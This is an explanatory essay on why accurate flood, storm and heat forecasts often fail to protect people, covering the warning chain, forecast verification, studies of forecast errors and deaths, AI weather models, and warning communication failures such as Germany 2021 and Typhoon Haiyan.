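# Why accurate hazard forecasts often fail to protect people, and what that means for evaluating AI decision support

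## From a forecast to a person out of danger

An early warning system is the people, instruments and procedures that turn signs of a coming hazard, such as a flood, storm or heatwave, into action by those in its path. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, describes a multi-hazard system as one through which people learn that dangerous weather is coming, and governments, communities and individuals learn how to limit the harm (WMO, 2023). In 2022 the UN began Early Warnings for All, a campaign to cover everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. By November 2026, 136 countries (70%) reported having a multi-hazard system, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026).

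A forecast is a statement of what a hazard will probably do, where and when, such as "The river will probably reach six metres at the bridge on Thursday night." A warning is a message telling particular people or authorities that they are in danger and what to do, such as "Leave the houses below the bridge by noon on Thursday." People can remain in danger after an accurate forecast because nobody sends a warning, or because they stay at home after one goes out. Hazards that forecasters predicted still kill people who could have moved or sheltered, and researchers and officials disagree about why.

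### The warning chain

The warning chain runs from the first sign of a hazard to a person out of danger. Its five steps are forecast, decision to warn, delivery, understanding and action, and different people are responsible for each.

The national weather service usually makes the forecast, though some countries have a separate agency for rivers. Its staff take readings from gauges, radar and satellites and feed them into computer models. Even at this step, the readings available vary widely from place to place. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 that some European countries have more weather stations that meet global standards than the whole of Africa.

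Somebody then has to decide whether the danger is likely and serious enough to warn about. For tornadoes in the United States, forecasters make that decision themselves. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Commerce Department's inspector general, describes the arrangement. A national centre issues tornado watches for whole counties, and one of 122 local offices issues the warning for the area under threat. Forecasters also brief emergency managers, broadcasters and public safety officers directly, which the agency calls decision support.

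Evacuating people generally takes someone with more authority than a forecaster. *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025), a yearly review that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction produces with WMO, describes an example from Barbados. On 4 August 2024, thunderstorms were building as a large outdoor concert was about to start. The meteorological service, working with the emergency management department and the Minister of Home Affairs, raised its thunderstorm watch to a warning, and the authorities postponed the concert and evacuated the venue. Lightning struck several times within five kilometres of the site that day.

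Phone networks, broadcasters and volunteers deliver the warnings. A tea farmer in Rwanda's Karongi district heard that heavy rain would come within 48 hours through women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani made landfall in Madagascar in February 2026, the Red Cross went door to door and reached 80,000 to 100,000 people with warnings and help to evacuate.

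People have to understand and believe a warning, and its writer shares responsibility for that. Linda Speight, an Oxford hydrometeorologist, argues in Hertford College's *Flood warnings that don’t break the banks* that a river level means little to most people. A good flood warning also includes what the water will do, for instance that it will rise fast and damage roads and houses.

The last step is action by households, farms, schools and firms, and by whoever runs the buses and shelters they rely on. A protective action is anything people do to avoid harm, such as evacuating, sheltering or moving livestock. The Rwandan farmer had time to reinforce her terraces, clear her water channels and store her dried tea leaves. Speight points out that even a reliable, clear warning is useless to someone who has no means of acting on it.

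Real warning chains are messier than a sequence of five steps. An emergency manager receives one warning and sends out another, and neighbours phone each other.

### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters check their forecasts against what happened, and for yes-or-no forecasts they start with a table of counts. The table below, from WMO's guide *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, uses made-up numbers for a year of daily rain forecasts.

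| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 (misses) | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of events that forecasters predicted or warned of. Rain fell on 105 days and they had forecast it on 82 of them, so the hit rate is 78%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings (here, rain forecasts) after which no event occurred. They forecast rain 120 times and it stayed dry 38 times, so the ratio is 32%. Neither number means much alone, because a forecaster who predicted rain every day would have a hit rate of 100% but a false alarm ratio of 71%.

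The share of forecasts that were correct is an even worse guide. It is 83% in this table, but always predicting a dry day would have scored 71% while missing every rainy day. The rarer the event, the higher the score for never predicting it, and deadly floods are very rare.

Many forecasts are given as probabilities, and the usual check for these is calibration, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of flooding on a hundred occasions, floods should follow on about thirty of them. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Rain fell on 29% of days in the table, so a forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning would have been almost perfectly calibrated over the year but would not have helped anyone choose a dry day for an outdoor event.

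Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. Forecasters want long lead times, but Speight notes that the further ahead they look, the less certain they can be. Someone therefore has to decide whether to warn early, when the forecast is more likely to be wrong, or wait and risk leaving people too little time to act.

Warnings for Canadian tornadoes show how much these measures can differ. Tornadoes are hard to warn about because many are weak and brief. The Northern Tornadoes Project, a Canadian research group, compared the government's warnings with all 179 tornadoes that it had confirmed over land in 2023 and 2024. Its *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) reports a hit rate of 36%, against a government target of 50%, and a false alarm ratio of 81%. The researchers counted a warning as a hit even if it came up to ten minutes after the tornado began.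 Only 26% of the tornadoes had a warning out before they started, and just under 21% had one at least ten minutes ahead. So a good part of the hits gave people at the start of the track no advance warning.

The American lead-time figure needs similar care. Bewley and colleagues explain that the National Weather Service splits each tornado's track into one-minute segments, calculates a lead time for each, enters zero for any segment without a warning, and takes the average. If forecasters issue a warning at the moment a tornado touches down, and the tornado stays on the ground for twenty minutes, the average lead time is about ten minutes, although people at the touchdown point had none.

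The Weather Service aims for a hit rate of at least 72%, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of no more than 71%. The last target allows most tornado warnings to be false alarms, which is reasonable if a missed tornado does far more harm than an unnecessary hour in the basement. The evaluators found that the agency had met its false alarm target in nine of twelve years and had consistently missed the other two targets.

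They also found that the Weather Service's parent agency has no official measure of tornado deaths or economic losses for tracking its progress, although a 2017 law set the goal of reducing both. Its official measures don't cover downstream outcomes such as deaths, illness, losses and evacuations, meaning what happens to people after somebody uses a forecast or recommendation.

### A thousand people in a flood's path

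An invented example shows how the steps combine. A river is about to flood a district of 1,000 people. The forecast comes in time for 90% of them. A warning reaches 60% of those (which covers both the decision to warn and the delivery). Of the people it reaches, 70% understand and believe it, and 60% of those are able to act.

| Step | Share who get through | People left | Protected if this step alone were perfect |
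|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in time | 90% | 900 | 252 |
| Warning arrives | 60% | 540 | 378 |
| Understands and believes | 70% | 378 | 324 |
| Able to act | 60% | 227 | 378 |

About 227 people get out of danger. The warning system leaves more than three quarters of the district unprotected, even though the forecast looks excellent and none of the four shares looks disastrous.

A perfect forecast would raise the number of people protected from 227 to 252. Keeping the same forecast but getting the warning to 90% of people instead of 60% would raise it to 340. The step whose improvement would protect the most additional people is called the limiting step, and in this district it is not the forecast. Delivery and ability to act would tie as the limiting step if both could be made perfect. They rarely can, so in practice the answer depends on how much each can be improved before the next flood.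 Phone alerts might reach many more people within a year, while giving everyone a car or a safe place to go would take much longer.

The first multiplication is plain arithmetic, because each percentage refers to the people who made it through the previous step. The what-ifs also assume that the steps are independent, so that changing one leaves the other three unchanged. That can easily be wrong, because people who have sat through several false alarms may stop believing warnings. In that case a better forecast does more good than the table shows. If perfect forecasting also raised belief from 70% to 80%, 288 people would be protected instead of 252.

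The dependence can also run the other way. The people whom warnings currently miss may be older, poorer or more isolated than the rest, and so less able to leave. Extending the warning from 60% to 90% reaches another 270 people. If only 30% of those who believe it can act, instead of 60%, the total is about 284 instead of 340. The gain is still bigger than a perfect forecast would bring with the other steps fixed, but only about half of what the simple calculation gives.

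### The long fall in deaths

Warnings can work, and the best-known evidence is the fall in disaster deaths over half a century. According to WMO's *Weather-related disasters increase over past 50 years* (2021), disasters involving weather, climate or water killed an average of 170 people a day in the 1970s and 1980s, 90 a day in the 1990s and 40 a day in the 2010s. The number of recorded disasters rose fivefold over the same fifty years, partly because reporting improved. An update, WMO's *Economic costs of weather-related disasters soars but early warnings save lives*, reports 22,608 deaths for 2020 and 2021 combined, or about 11,300 a year, which is below the yearly average for the 2010s.

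WMO attributes the fall in disaster deaths to better early warnings and disaster management. The fall is real, but a few catastrophes dominate the early figures. Droughts in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Sudan between 1973 and 1983 killed 650,000 people, roughly half of all the deaths in the 1970s and 1980s. Without those droughts, the average for the two decades would be around 80 deaths a day, and the later decline would be by half instead of three quarters. Flood and storm warnings had little to do with the end of famines on that scale.

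Cyclones are a better example. Bangladesh and Myanmar have both suffered single storms that killed tens of thousands of people or more, and Cyclone Nargis killed 138,366 as recently as 2008. When Cyclone Mocha struck both countries in 2023, Petteri Taalas, then WMO's Secretary-General, said such death rates were history. He credited both warnings and disaster management, and the death tolls don't show how much each contributed.

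The same difficulty affects a comparison that UN officials often cite. Global Issues, citing the UN's 2026 review, reported that countries with substantial to comprehensive warning systems have disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than countries with limited to moderate ones. Countries with better systems also tend to have sturdier houses, better roads and more money, so warnings probably account for only part of the gap.

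Single events are more persuasive evidence of whether the whole chain from forecast to evacuation can work. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first threat messages within ten minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. In the Galápagos Islands, authorities moved more than 2,300 people out of high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived.

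### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why a warning chain fails even though forecasters saw the hazard coming. The first is that the forecast is still not precise enough, because forecasters can name the region and the day when people need to know the valley and the hour. The second is that the warning never arrives, or that people do not understand or believe it. The third is that authorities receive the forecast but do not act in time, which was the focus of much of the criticism after the Texas floods of July 2025. The fourth is that people receive and believe the warning but cannot act on it.

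The choice between them matters for AI decision support, meaning AI systems whose predictions or recommendations people use when deciding what to do. This includes AI forecasting models when officials or households act on their output, and would include a system that recommended which streets to evacuate first. In the invented district, an AI model that made the forecast perfect would get 25 more people out of danger, while a tool that helped officials warn 90% of residents would get 113 more out, if the other steps stayed the same. A score for forecast accuracy would measure only the improvement from the first.

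## First view: the forecast is still not good enough

In the invented district, the forecast came in time for 90% of residents, so making it perfect helped little. People who think accuracy still limits protection would dispute that 90%. It is too high for tornadoes, since Canadian forecasters issued warnings before touchdown for only 26% of them. For floods and heat, they argue, a forecast can score well across a region and a season but still be wrong or too vague where and when someone dies.

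The best evidence that small errors kill comes from something undramatic, the ordinary forecast of tomorrow's temperature.

### Errors of one degree

In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the actual temperature in that county on that day and the temperature the National Weather Service had forecast a day ahead. The forecasts were already good, with a typical error of a little over 1°C, which shrank by about a quarter over the twelve years.

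The three economists compared days in the same county and season that turned out equally hot but had different forecast errors. Simply comparing deaths after good and bad forecasts could mislead, because unusual weather is hard to forecast and may also be dangerous in itself. Among the days they compared, differences in forecast error should be close to random, because a forecaster who saw an error coming would have corrected it. Some unmeasured feature of the weather could still have both spoiled forecasts and killed people, but adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the analysis hardly changed the results. They added up deaths over six days, so that a death that came a day or two early would not look like an extra one.

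On days with a forecast average above 30°C (very hot days, since the average includes the night), each degree by which the forecast was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people, about 3% of a normal day's deaths. Forecasts that were too hot made no detectable difference. Below freezing, each degree by which the forecast was too warm added 0.013 deaths per 100,000, and forecasts that were too cold made no detectable difference. In both cases, deaths rose detectably only when the weather was more extreme than forecast. In a summary for IZA World of Labor, the economists suggest that errors matter more in heat because heat can kill within a day, while cold often kills through infections that take longer.

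Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save 2,243 lives a year, with a statistical range of roughly 1,000 to 3,500. Even the central figure is only about one US death in 1,100. But better forecasts are cheap relative to their benefits. At the recent pace of improvement, halving the errors would take 22 years. If the Weather Service spent its entire budget of about $1 billion a year on accuracy over those 22 years, it would cost about $16 billion in present value. Shrader and colleagues put the benefit over the rest of the century at $112 billion, after subtracting what people spend and give up when they act on forecasts.

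Only 46 of the 2,243 lives would be saved on the hottest days, because the average American sees about six of them a year and their forecasts are already the most accurate. Most of the gain comes from the 188 days a year when the forecast average temperature is between 15°C and 30°C. An error on those days adds very little risk for any one person but affects a great many people. The study is therefore strong evidence that accuracy matters, but weaker evidence that inaccurate forecasts are what leave people unprotected in a heatwave.

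### When a better forecast saves nobody

More accurate forecasts do not necessarily save lives. Imagine a city where 100 people die on a certain kind of hot day if the forecast is exactly right. On half of such days the forecast is 2°C too cool, people take fewer precautions, and 106 die. On the other half, the forecast is 2°C too hot, and the table shows two possibilities for those days.

| | 2°C too cool | 2°C too hot | Average with 2°C errors | Average with 1°C errors | Exact forecasts |
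|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra caution saves lives | 106 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra caution saves nobody | 106 | 100 | 103 | 101.5 | 100 |

In the first row, forecasts that are too hot prevent as many deaths as forecasts that are too cool cause, so the errors cancel out and a perfect forecast would save nobody on balance. In the second row, the errors don't cancel and every improvement in accuracy saves lives, because deaths are a convex function of the forecast error. On average, errors in both directions therefore lead to more deaths than no error. If the function were concave, with too-hot forecasts preventing more deaths than too-cool ones caused, more accurate forecasts would increase deaths.

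Reasoning alone can't show which row describes the real world. Some precautions, such as checking on elderly neighbours, protect people more the more they are used, which points to the first row. Others, such as wearing a heavy coat, help at one temperature and do harm at another. Shrader and colleagues therefore looked at deaths, which support the second row, though the evidence for convexity is weak on the coldest days.

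For small forecast errors, the extra deaths are about half the curvature (how sharply the curve bends) times the variance (the average squared error). On days between 15°C and 30°C, Shrader and colleagues estimated a curvature of 0.0055 deaths per 100,000 people per squared degree, and a typical error of 1.03°C. Halving the error removes three quarters of the variance, or about 0.8 squared degrees. That prevents about 0.0022 deaths per 100,000 people per day (half of 0.0055 times 0.8). Over 188 days and 310 million people, this saves about 1,280 lives, which matches their figure of 1,291 apart from rounding.

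Lemoine, Shrader and Bakkensen advise against adding a degree to every summer forecast, even though forecasts that are too hot appear to do no harm. If people noticed that forecasts were consistently too hot, they could start to use them differently or trust them less, and hot errors might then do harm.

### Two billion dollars a hurricane

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) compares county wind forecasts from the three days before landfall with the winds that arrived, for the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Among counties with equally strong winds, those whose forecasts were 8 to 10 metres per second too low suffered over $220 million more damage than those with accurate forecasts. Errors that large occurred in about 1.7% of cases.

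They also traced one way in which forecasts lead to protection. The federal government gives counties money for emergency measures such as evacuations, temporary levees and generators. Counties forecast to get hurricane-force winds received $36 million more than counties forecast to get light winds. The records don't show when counties spent the money, so some of it may have paid for rescues after landfall. But if that were the main explanation, the amounts would have risen with the forecast errors that became visible only at landfall, and they did not.

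In 2007 Congress ordered a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed, which had been shrinking by 0.03 metres per second a year, then began to shrink by 0.21 a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster progress has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019. The estimate assumes that progress would otherwise have stayed slow. It is also a poor measure of lives saved, because Molina and Rudik convert deaths into dollars and add them to the property damage. It covers only wind, although water causes around 60% of hurricane damage in the United States.

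### Right for the region, vague for the valley

The temperature and hurricane studies both use county averages. Shrader and colleagues point out in a footnote that a one-degree error in a county's daily average can hide a much larger error at a particular place or hour. The problem is far worse for rain, because a thunderstorm can flood one valley and leave the next dry.

Suppose a region has thirty valleys, and forecasters say in the afternoon that a storm will flood one of them overnight. Such forecasts are right nine times out of ten, which is an excellent record, but the chance of a flood in any one valley that night is only 3%. If officials evacuated all thirty valleys at 3 a.m., at least twenty-nine of the evacuations would be unnecessary. A family would hear such a forecast about 33 times for every flood in its own valley. The emergency coordinator of Kerr County, Texas, said the forecasts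 before the July 2025 flood looked like earlier ones, and forecasts at this scale will often look alike to residents.

A later forecast that gave one valley a 50% chance of flooding within two hours would be wrong far more often than the regional one but much more useful to that family. This is the strongest part of the case for accuracy, because it explains how a forecast can verify perfectly and still give nobody a reason to leave. But even a 3% chance of a deadly flood, which is too low to justify evacuating a town, is high enough to justify moving a campsite back from the river or paying someone to watch the gauge all night.

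### Forecasts in poor countries

All the estimates so far come from a country with some of the best forecasts in the world. Linsenmeier and Shrader, in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, found that seven-day temperature forecasts for rich countries are, on average, more accurate than one-day forecasts for poor countries. Forecasts have improved steadily since 1985, but the gap persists.

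Part of the cause is that weather is harder to predict in some regions. The other causes are easier to address. Poorer countries have fewer weather stations and weather balloons, and the ones they have report less often. They also seem to have less capacity to issue official local forecasts.

This gap could cause many deaths. Extra deaths grow with the square of the forecast error, so if people in a poor country responded to forecasts as Americans do, halving errors twice as large as American ones would save four times as many lives per head as halving the American errors. That is a big assumption, though. Our World in Data notes that low-income countries often have no early warning system at all, so better forecasts may not reach the people at risk.

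### What AI models have changed

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion for each box, step by step into the future. An AI weather model instead learns from a few decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeats the process from its own output until the forecast covers several days. Training takes a lot of computing, but the trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single specialised chip. Weather services can therefore run it without the supercomputer that a traditional model needs. AI flood models learn in a similar way from records of rainfall and river flow in many river basins, which lets them make predictions for rivers that have no gauge.

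Developers usually train weather models to keep the average error small, which can make the models underestimate extremes. If a storm might strike either of two towns, forecasting a strong storm in the wrong one counts as two errors, a miss in one town and a false alarm in the other. A forecast of moderate wind in both gets a better score, though neither town will see moderate wind. In *Forecasting European temperature-related mortality in Summer 2024*, Holmberg and Olivetti (2026) measured how this can affect forecasts of deaths. They took temperature forecasts from two European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) models, one traditional and one AI, and converted them into forecasts of deaths using known links between temperature and deaths in 854 European cities. The AI model had the lower average temperature error at every lead time from one to ten days. Yet up to five days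 ahead its forecasts of deaths were no more accurate than the traditional model's, and it underestimated deaths more consistently.

Their study covers one summer and uses a single best-guess forecast from each model. Newer AI models that forecast a range of possible outcomes with probabilities do much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested them on extreme heat over land worldwide. They beat ECMWF's set of traditional forecasts in every region and at every lead time, missed fewer record-breaking events, and were better calibrated for the rarest temperatures. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most of the weather variables and lead times in its tests, even for events beyond anything in the local record. There had been serious doubt that models that learn only from the past could forecast such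 events.

Wessel and colleagues blame many of the earlier poor results on unfair comparisons. A best-guess AI forecast is roughly the average of the possible outcomes, while a single run of a traditional model is one possible outcome, so the traditional run will contain more extremes whether or not it puts them in the right place. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this view. It scores each model by how much information its forecasts carry, and even older best-guess AI models scored higher than ECMWF's traditional model on most extremes of temperature, wind, pressure and rain.

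AI has already improved the forecast step, and the old objection that it fails on extremes no longer holds for heat. But many of these comparisons may not show how well a model forecasts for a single valley at 3 a.m., because they use a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometres from north to south, and a whole valley can fit between two of them. Global average scores also hide differences between countries. *SAFE* (2025) proposes scoring AI models separately by country and income level, and test sets such as Extreme Weather Bench concentrate on damaging events. AI forecasting also still needs weather stations, because every forecast starts from observations of the present. In the Columbia SIPA interview *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader expects much of the coming progress in models to come from AI but still calls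 observations the crucial input.

### Who can use a better forecast

The estimates of lives and money saved are based on people who already receive forecasts and can mostly act on them. In the 2023 study, a forecast one degree hotter on a very hot day led Americans to spend about 40 minutes less on leisure, and households used slightly more electricity. Accounting for official heat warnings did not change the estimated effect of forecast errors on deaths, so the savings seem to come mainly from people who look at tomorrow's temperature and change their plans. That process has few steps that could fail, whereas protecting people from a flood at night requires an official to make a decision, a phone to ring and a road to still be open.

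Even within the United States, the benefit was uneven. Accurate forecasts reduced deaths more among white Americans than among others, although earlier research suggests that heat is more dangerous for people of colour. Shrader and colleagues think differences in information, trust or the ability to act are more likely reasons than differences in what people want. Counties with more air conditioning also tended to gain more from accuracy on very hot and very cold days, which makes sense because a forecast of dangerous heat is most useful to people who have a cool room to stay in.

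*Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* (Shrader, Thies and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far more accurate forecasts could reduce US heat deaths. The study extended the earlier analysis to deaths up to 2022 and surveyed US forecasters on how accurate they expect forecasts to become. Only 11 of the 48 participants gave usable numbers. The median expectation was that errors would halve by 2100, which would reduce heat deaths by an estimated 18%. With faster progress the reduction would be 25%, and perfect day-ahead forecasts would save few lives beyond that. About three quarters of American heat deaths would remain, even though nearly everyone in the country can see the forecast.

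Those projections assume that people will keep responding to forecasts as they do now. Thies told Columbia SIPA that people might rely more heavily on near-perfect forecasts, which could save more lives or leave people worse off on the one day when the forecast is wrong.

The researchers also asked the forecasters how they would spend a 10% increase in their organisation's budget. Most of their top choices for making forecasts more accurate were better models, data and computers, but two of their top three choices for helping the public were ways of improving communication.

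## Second view: the warning is not received, understood or believed

In the invented district, 900 people had a forecast in time, but only 378 of them received a warning, understood it and believed it. The second view is that most real losses happen at this stage, between an official sending a message and a household deciding to leave.

In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) divided the process between warning and response into smaller steps, drawing on research into how people respond to floods, hurricanes, chemical leaks and other emergencies. A correct warning can fail at any of these steps.

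### From hearing to leaving

Before a household can act on a warning, it has to receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado threatened Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but they did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. In many places along the Oregon coast, mountains block the government's weather radio signal. People may also ignore a warning because they are busy, or fail to understand it because it contains a term like "Saffir-Simpson category".

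People who understand a warning still have to decide whether the threat is real, and people routinely go on believing that things are normal despite evidence to the contrary. Then they have to decide whether the threat applies to them. A family may accept that the river will flood but assume that the water won't reach their house. Most studies have found that people who expect to be harmed themselves are more likely to evacuate.

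Next, people need something they can do. Lindell and Perry say an evacuation plan needs at least a destination, a route and a means of transport, but official advice often leaves out such details. Authorities that tell people to boil their drinking water, for example, often don't say whether they should also boil water for making ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables.

People who are unsure at any of these points are likely to look for confirmation by ringing a relative, switching on the television or watching what the neighbours do. This is sensible, and people who manage to confirm a warning may be more likely to follow it. But it takes time, and in many disasters so many people phone at once that calls don't get through. If the message was vague, people can keep checking until it is too late to leave. Even those who have decided to go often put it off. Many people wait until the last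 minute to flee a hurricane and don't allow for how much bad weather and traffic will slow them down.

Lindell and Perry conclude that people rarely panic, and that they respond badly more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly. The second view depends heavily on that claim. Lindell and Perry concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. Their model includes almost everything, even the lack of a car, so it can describe nearly any failure after the event. Researchers have to ask people to find out at which steps the most of them drop out.

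### Warnings that never arrive

Floods in Germany in July 2021 killed 189 people, almost all of them in two western states, although European and German forecasters had been predicting the storm system since 11 July, three days before the worst of it. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, surveyed 1,315 residents of the two states online between late August and mid-October. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 35% had received no warning, as had 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate, where 135 people died. Many of the others heard late. Among people in Rhineland-Palatinate who received a warning and reported which day it came, only about 35% were warned before 14 July, when the flooding began in many places.

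Surveys after earlier German floods suggest that many people normally receive no warning of a fast flood. After the slowly rising river floods of 2006, 2011 and 2013, only 5% to 10% of residents in most of the affected states had received no warning, but after cloudbursts over cities the share was more than half. Thieken and colleagues argue that the share should have been considerably lower in 2021, because forecasters had predicted the storm days ahead.

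The survey could not include people who died. The researchers recruited through Facebook, local newspapers and mayors, and very few people over 80 took part, although older people were heavily overrepresented among the victims. The share who received no warning may therefore have been higher among those in most danger than among respondents. On the other hand, the survey could overstate the share if people who were angry that nobody had warned them were keener to respond.

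One reason warnings did not reach people was that Germans had to sign up for warning apps. In Ahrweiler, the worst-hit district, only about 18% of residents had subscribed to the app that the district used. Germany has since introduced cell broadcast, which sends alerts to mobile phones without any sign-up. Many respondents also wanted sirens, probably because the flood had cut off power and phone networks.

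A message on a public page can reach even fewer people. *Beyond community networks* (Tansakul, 2026) reports a survey of over 200 people in seven villages in Khuekkhak, southern Thailand, about floods in October 2025. The municipality had posted forecasts of heavy rain on Facebook and its website and urged residents to be careful, but only 16% of respondents first learned of the flood risk through official municipal channels. More than a third first noticed the danger by watching the rain or the rising water, and nearly a quarter first heard from Facebook posts by people they knew.

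The 16% probably understates the municipality's reach, because the question was about where people heard first, and some friends may have been passing on the official forecast. But people who saw the water rise before they heard any warning had very little lead time, however useful the forecast was to the officials who posted it.

Residents pieced the news together from neighbours and from group chats on LINE, a messaging app. Tansakul thinks the municipality could support those networks with reliable information, rather than only trying to raise the 16%. Tansakul worries more about people outside the networks. Older and housebound residents depended on relatives or neighbours to pass warnings on. People living in Khuekkhak without official registration could miss out on group chats that required a personal invitation. The area is also popular with tourists, and Tansakul found no updates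 in English. A trial with volunteers in the Indian state of Bihar has tested how much local messengers can add.

### Believing the warning and picturing the wrong flood

Most Germans who received a warning in 2021 did not dismiss it. On a six-point scale, 48% chose one of the top two ratings for its credibility and 9% chose one of the bottom two. Yet 85% did not expect very severe flooding, and 46% said they did not know how to protect themselves. A third of the sample received no warning and nearly half of the rest did not know how to protect themselves, so little more than a third had both a warning and at least some idea of how to respond.

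The warnings help to explain this. At 7:35 p.m. on 14 July, an app message in Ahrweiler forecast that the river Ahr would rise above five metres. A once-in-a-century flood there is about 3.7 metres. The message advised people to keep out of cellars and underground car parks, not to drive on flooded streets, and to clear drains. Within an hour, houses in one riverside municipality were half under water. (Officials did not tell people to evacuate until 11:09 p.m., a decision discussed under the third view.) Anyone who knew the river's history could have worked out that five metres meant catastrophe, but the advice was suited to a much smaller flood.

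Press coverage was even less helpful, because only about a third of the reports that mentioned warnings gave any advice on what to do. In the survey, people who had received an official warning knew better how to protect themselves than people who had received none, but those who had heard from the news, from friends or through their own searches did not. Experience also made a clear difference, and people knew more with each earlier flood they had lived through.

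The best-known case of a misunderstood warning is Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines on 8 November 2013. Many of them drowned in the storm surge, seawater pushed ashore by the storm's winds. Forecasters predicted the surge quite well. The day before landfall, the national weather agency, PAGASA, warned that it could reach seven metres, and surveyors later measured heights of up to six metres near the shore in the city of Tacloban. *Assessing early warning efforts for Typhoon Haiyan in Leyte* (Ocon and Neussner, 2015) describes an assessment for the German aid agency GIZ that included interviews with 41 survivors. Many residents, and some of the politicians responsible for them, admitted that they did not know the term "storm surge". One interviewee thought that people would have left if the authorities had called it a tsunami. Many of the residents questioned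 for *Storm surge awareness in the Philippines prior to Typhoon Haiyan* (Esteban, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2016) suggested the same.

The unfamiliar term "storm surge" may not explain why thousands of people died in the typhoon. In March 2014, IRIDeS (2015), a disaster research institute at Tohoku University in Japan, questioned 642 residents of Tacloban and two neighbouring towns. Only 12.8% had recognised the term before the typhoon, but about 70% had left their homes. Even if everyone who recognised the term left, at least 330 of the people questioned evacuated without knowing it. Jibiki, Kure and colleagues (2016) analysed the problem statistically in *Analysis of early warning systems* and could not conclude that misunderstanding the term had led directly to people underestimating the typhoon or staying at home.

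Whether people expected the storm to hurt them did matter. Before the typhoon, 56% of the residents IRIDeS questioned expected little damage to their family or house, and only 27% expected a lot. The sea or wind then carried off 55% of the respondents' houses and badly damaged another 31%. People who had not underestimated the storm were more likely to evacuate. Among those who stayed at home, 65% said one reason was that they had not expected such a large wave. In terms of Lindell and Perry's model, the warning failed less at understanding than at the next step, where people judge whether a threat applies to them personally. The word "tsunami" might have helped there too, because Filipinos had seen on television what a tsunami does, but nobody could test that afterwards.

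### Telling people what the weather will do

If people understand a forecast but can't picture its consequences, the natural remedy is to describe those consequences, as Speight recommends for floods. A standard warning gives the strength of the hazard, such as winds of 130 kilometres an hour. An impact-based warning adds what the hazard will do, such as tear off roofs or sweep away cars. The rationale, as Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2018) describe it, is that people tend to underreact to weather warnings largely because they don't understand what severe weather can do or how to respond.

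Experiments give this idea only partial support. *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* reports an online survey of 1,364 New Zealanders, half of whom read an impact-based warning of an imaginary windstorm and half a standard warning. Those who read the impact-based warning felt more threatened and concerned, and better understood what the storm might do, but they were no more likely to intend to take action.

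*Communicating Increased Risk* reports a more encouraging result from three American experiments in which participants played a factory manager as a storm approached. They were more likely to close the plant and have the staff take shelter if the tornado warning included extra text about the hazard and its impact. But the factory was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by closing it.

In the most demanding test, reported in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to receive either standard or impact-based warnings of actual, potentially dangerous weather. Warnings that described impacts changed behaviour no more than standard warnings did. People responded more when the event was closer in time, perhaps because fear of an imminent event moved them to act and the extra detail added little.

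Impact wording can still be useful. Most people already know what a gale does, so describing one may not tell them much. A sentence about houses floating away would add the most when an event is far outside local experience, as in the Ahr valley in 2021 and Tacloban in 2013. Researchers can hardly run a randomised experiment on such an event, so the case for impact wording in the worst disasters rests mainly on surveys of survivors.

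Extra wording in a warning can also matter because it can trigger phone alerts. *Tornadoes Without Warning* (Ellis, Corey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 287 residents of Knox County, Tennessee, after a tornado struck in August 2023 without a tornado warning. Forecasters had issued a tornado watch and several thunderstorm warnings, one of which was labelled "tornado possible". That label seems to have had little effect on how likely people thought a tornado was. But more people received a thunderstorm warning than the watch, probably because another label, for destructive damage, triggered an alert on mobile phones. Forecasters added the destructive damage label only after the tornado had gone.

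### Giving people the odds

An American tornado warning is an outline on a map, and everyone inside it gets the same message, although some are in much more danger than others. Some forecasters would rather give the public probabilities. Earlier studies reviewed in *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) found that people tend to assume the middle of the outline is the most dangerous place, when it is the edge nearest the storm.

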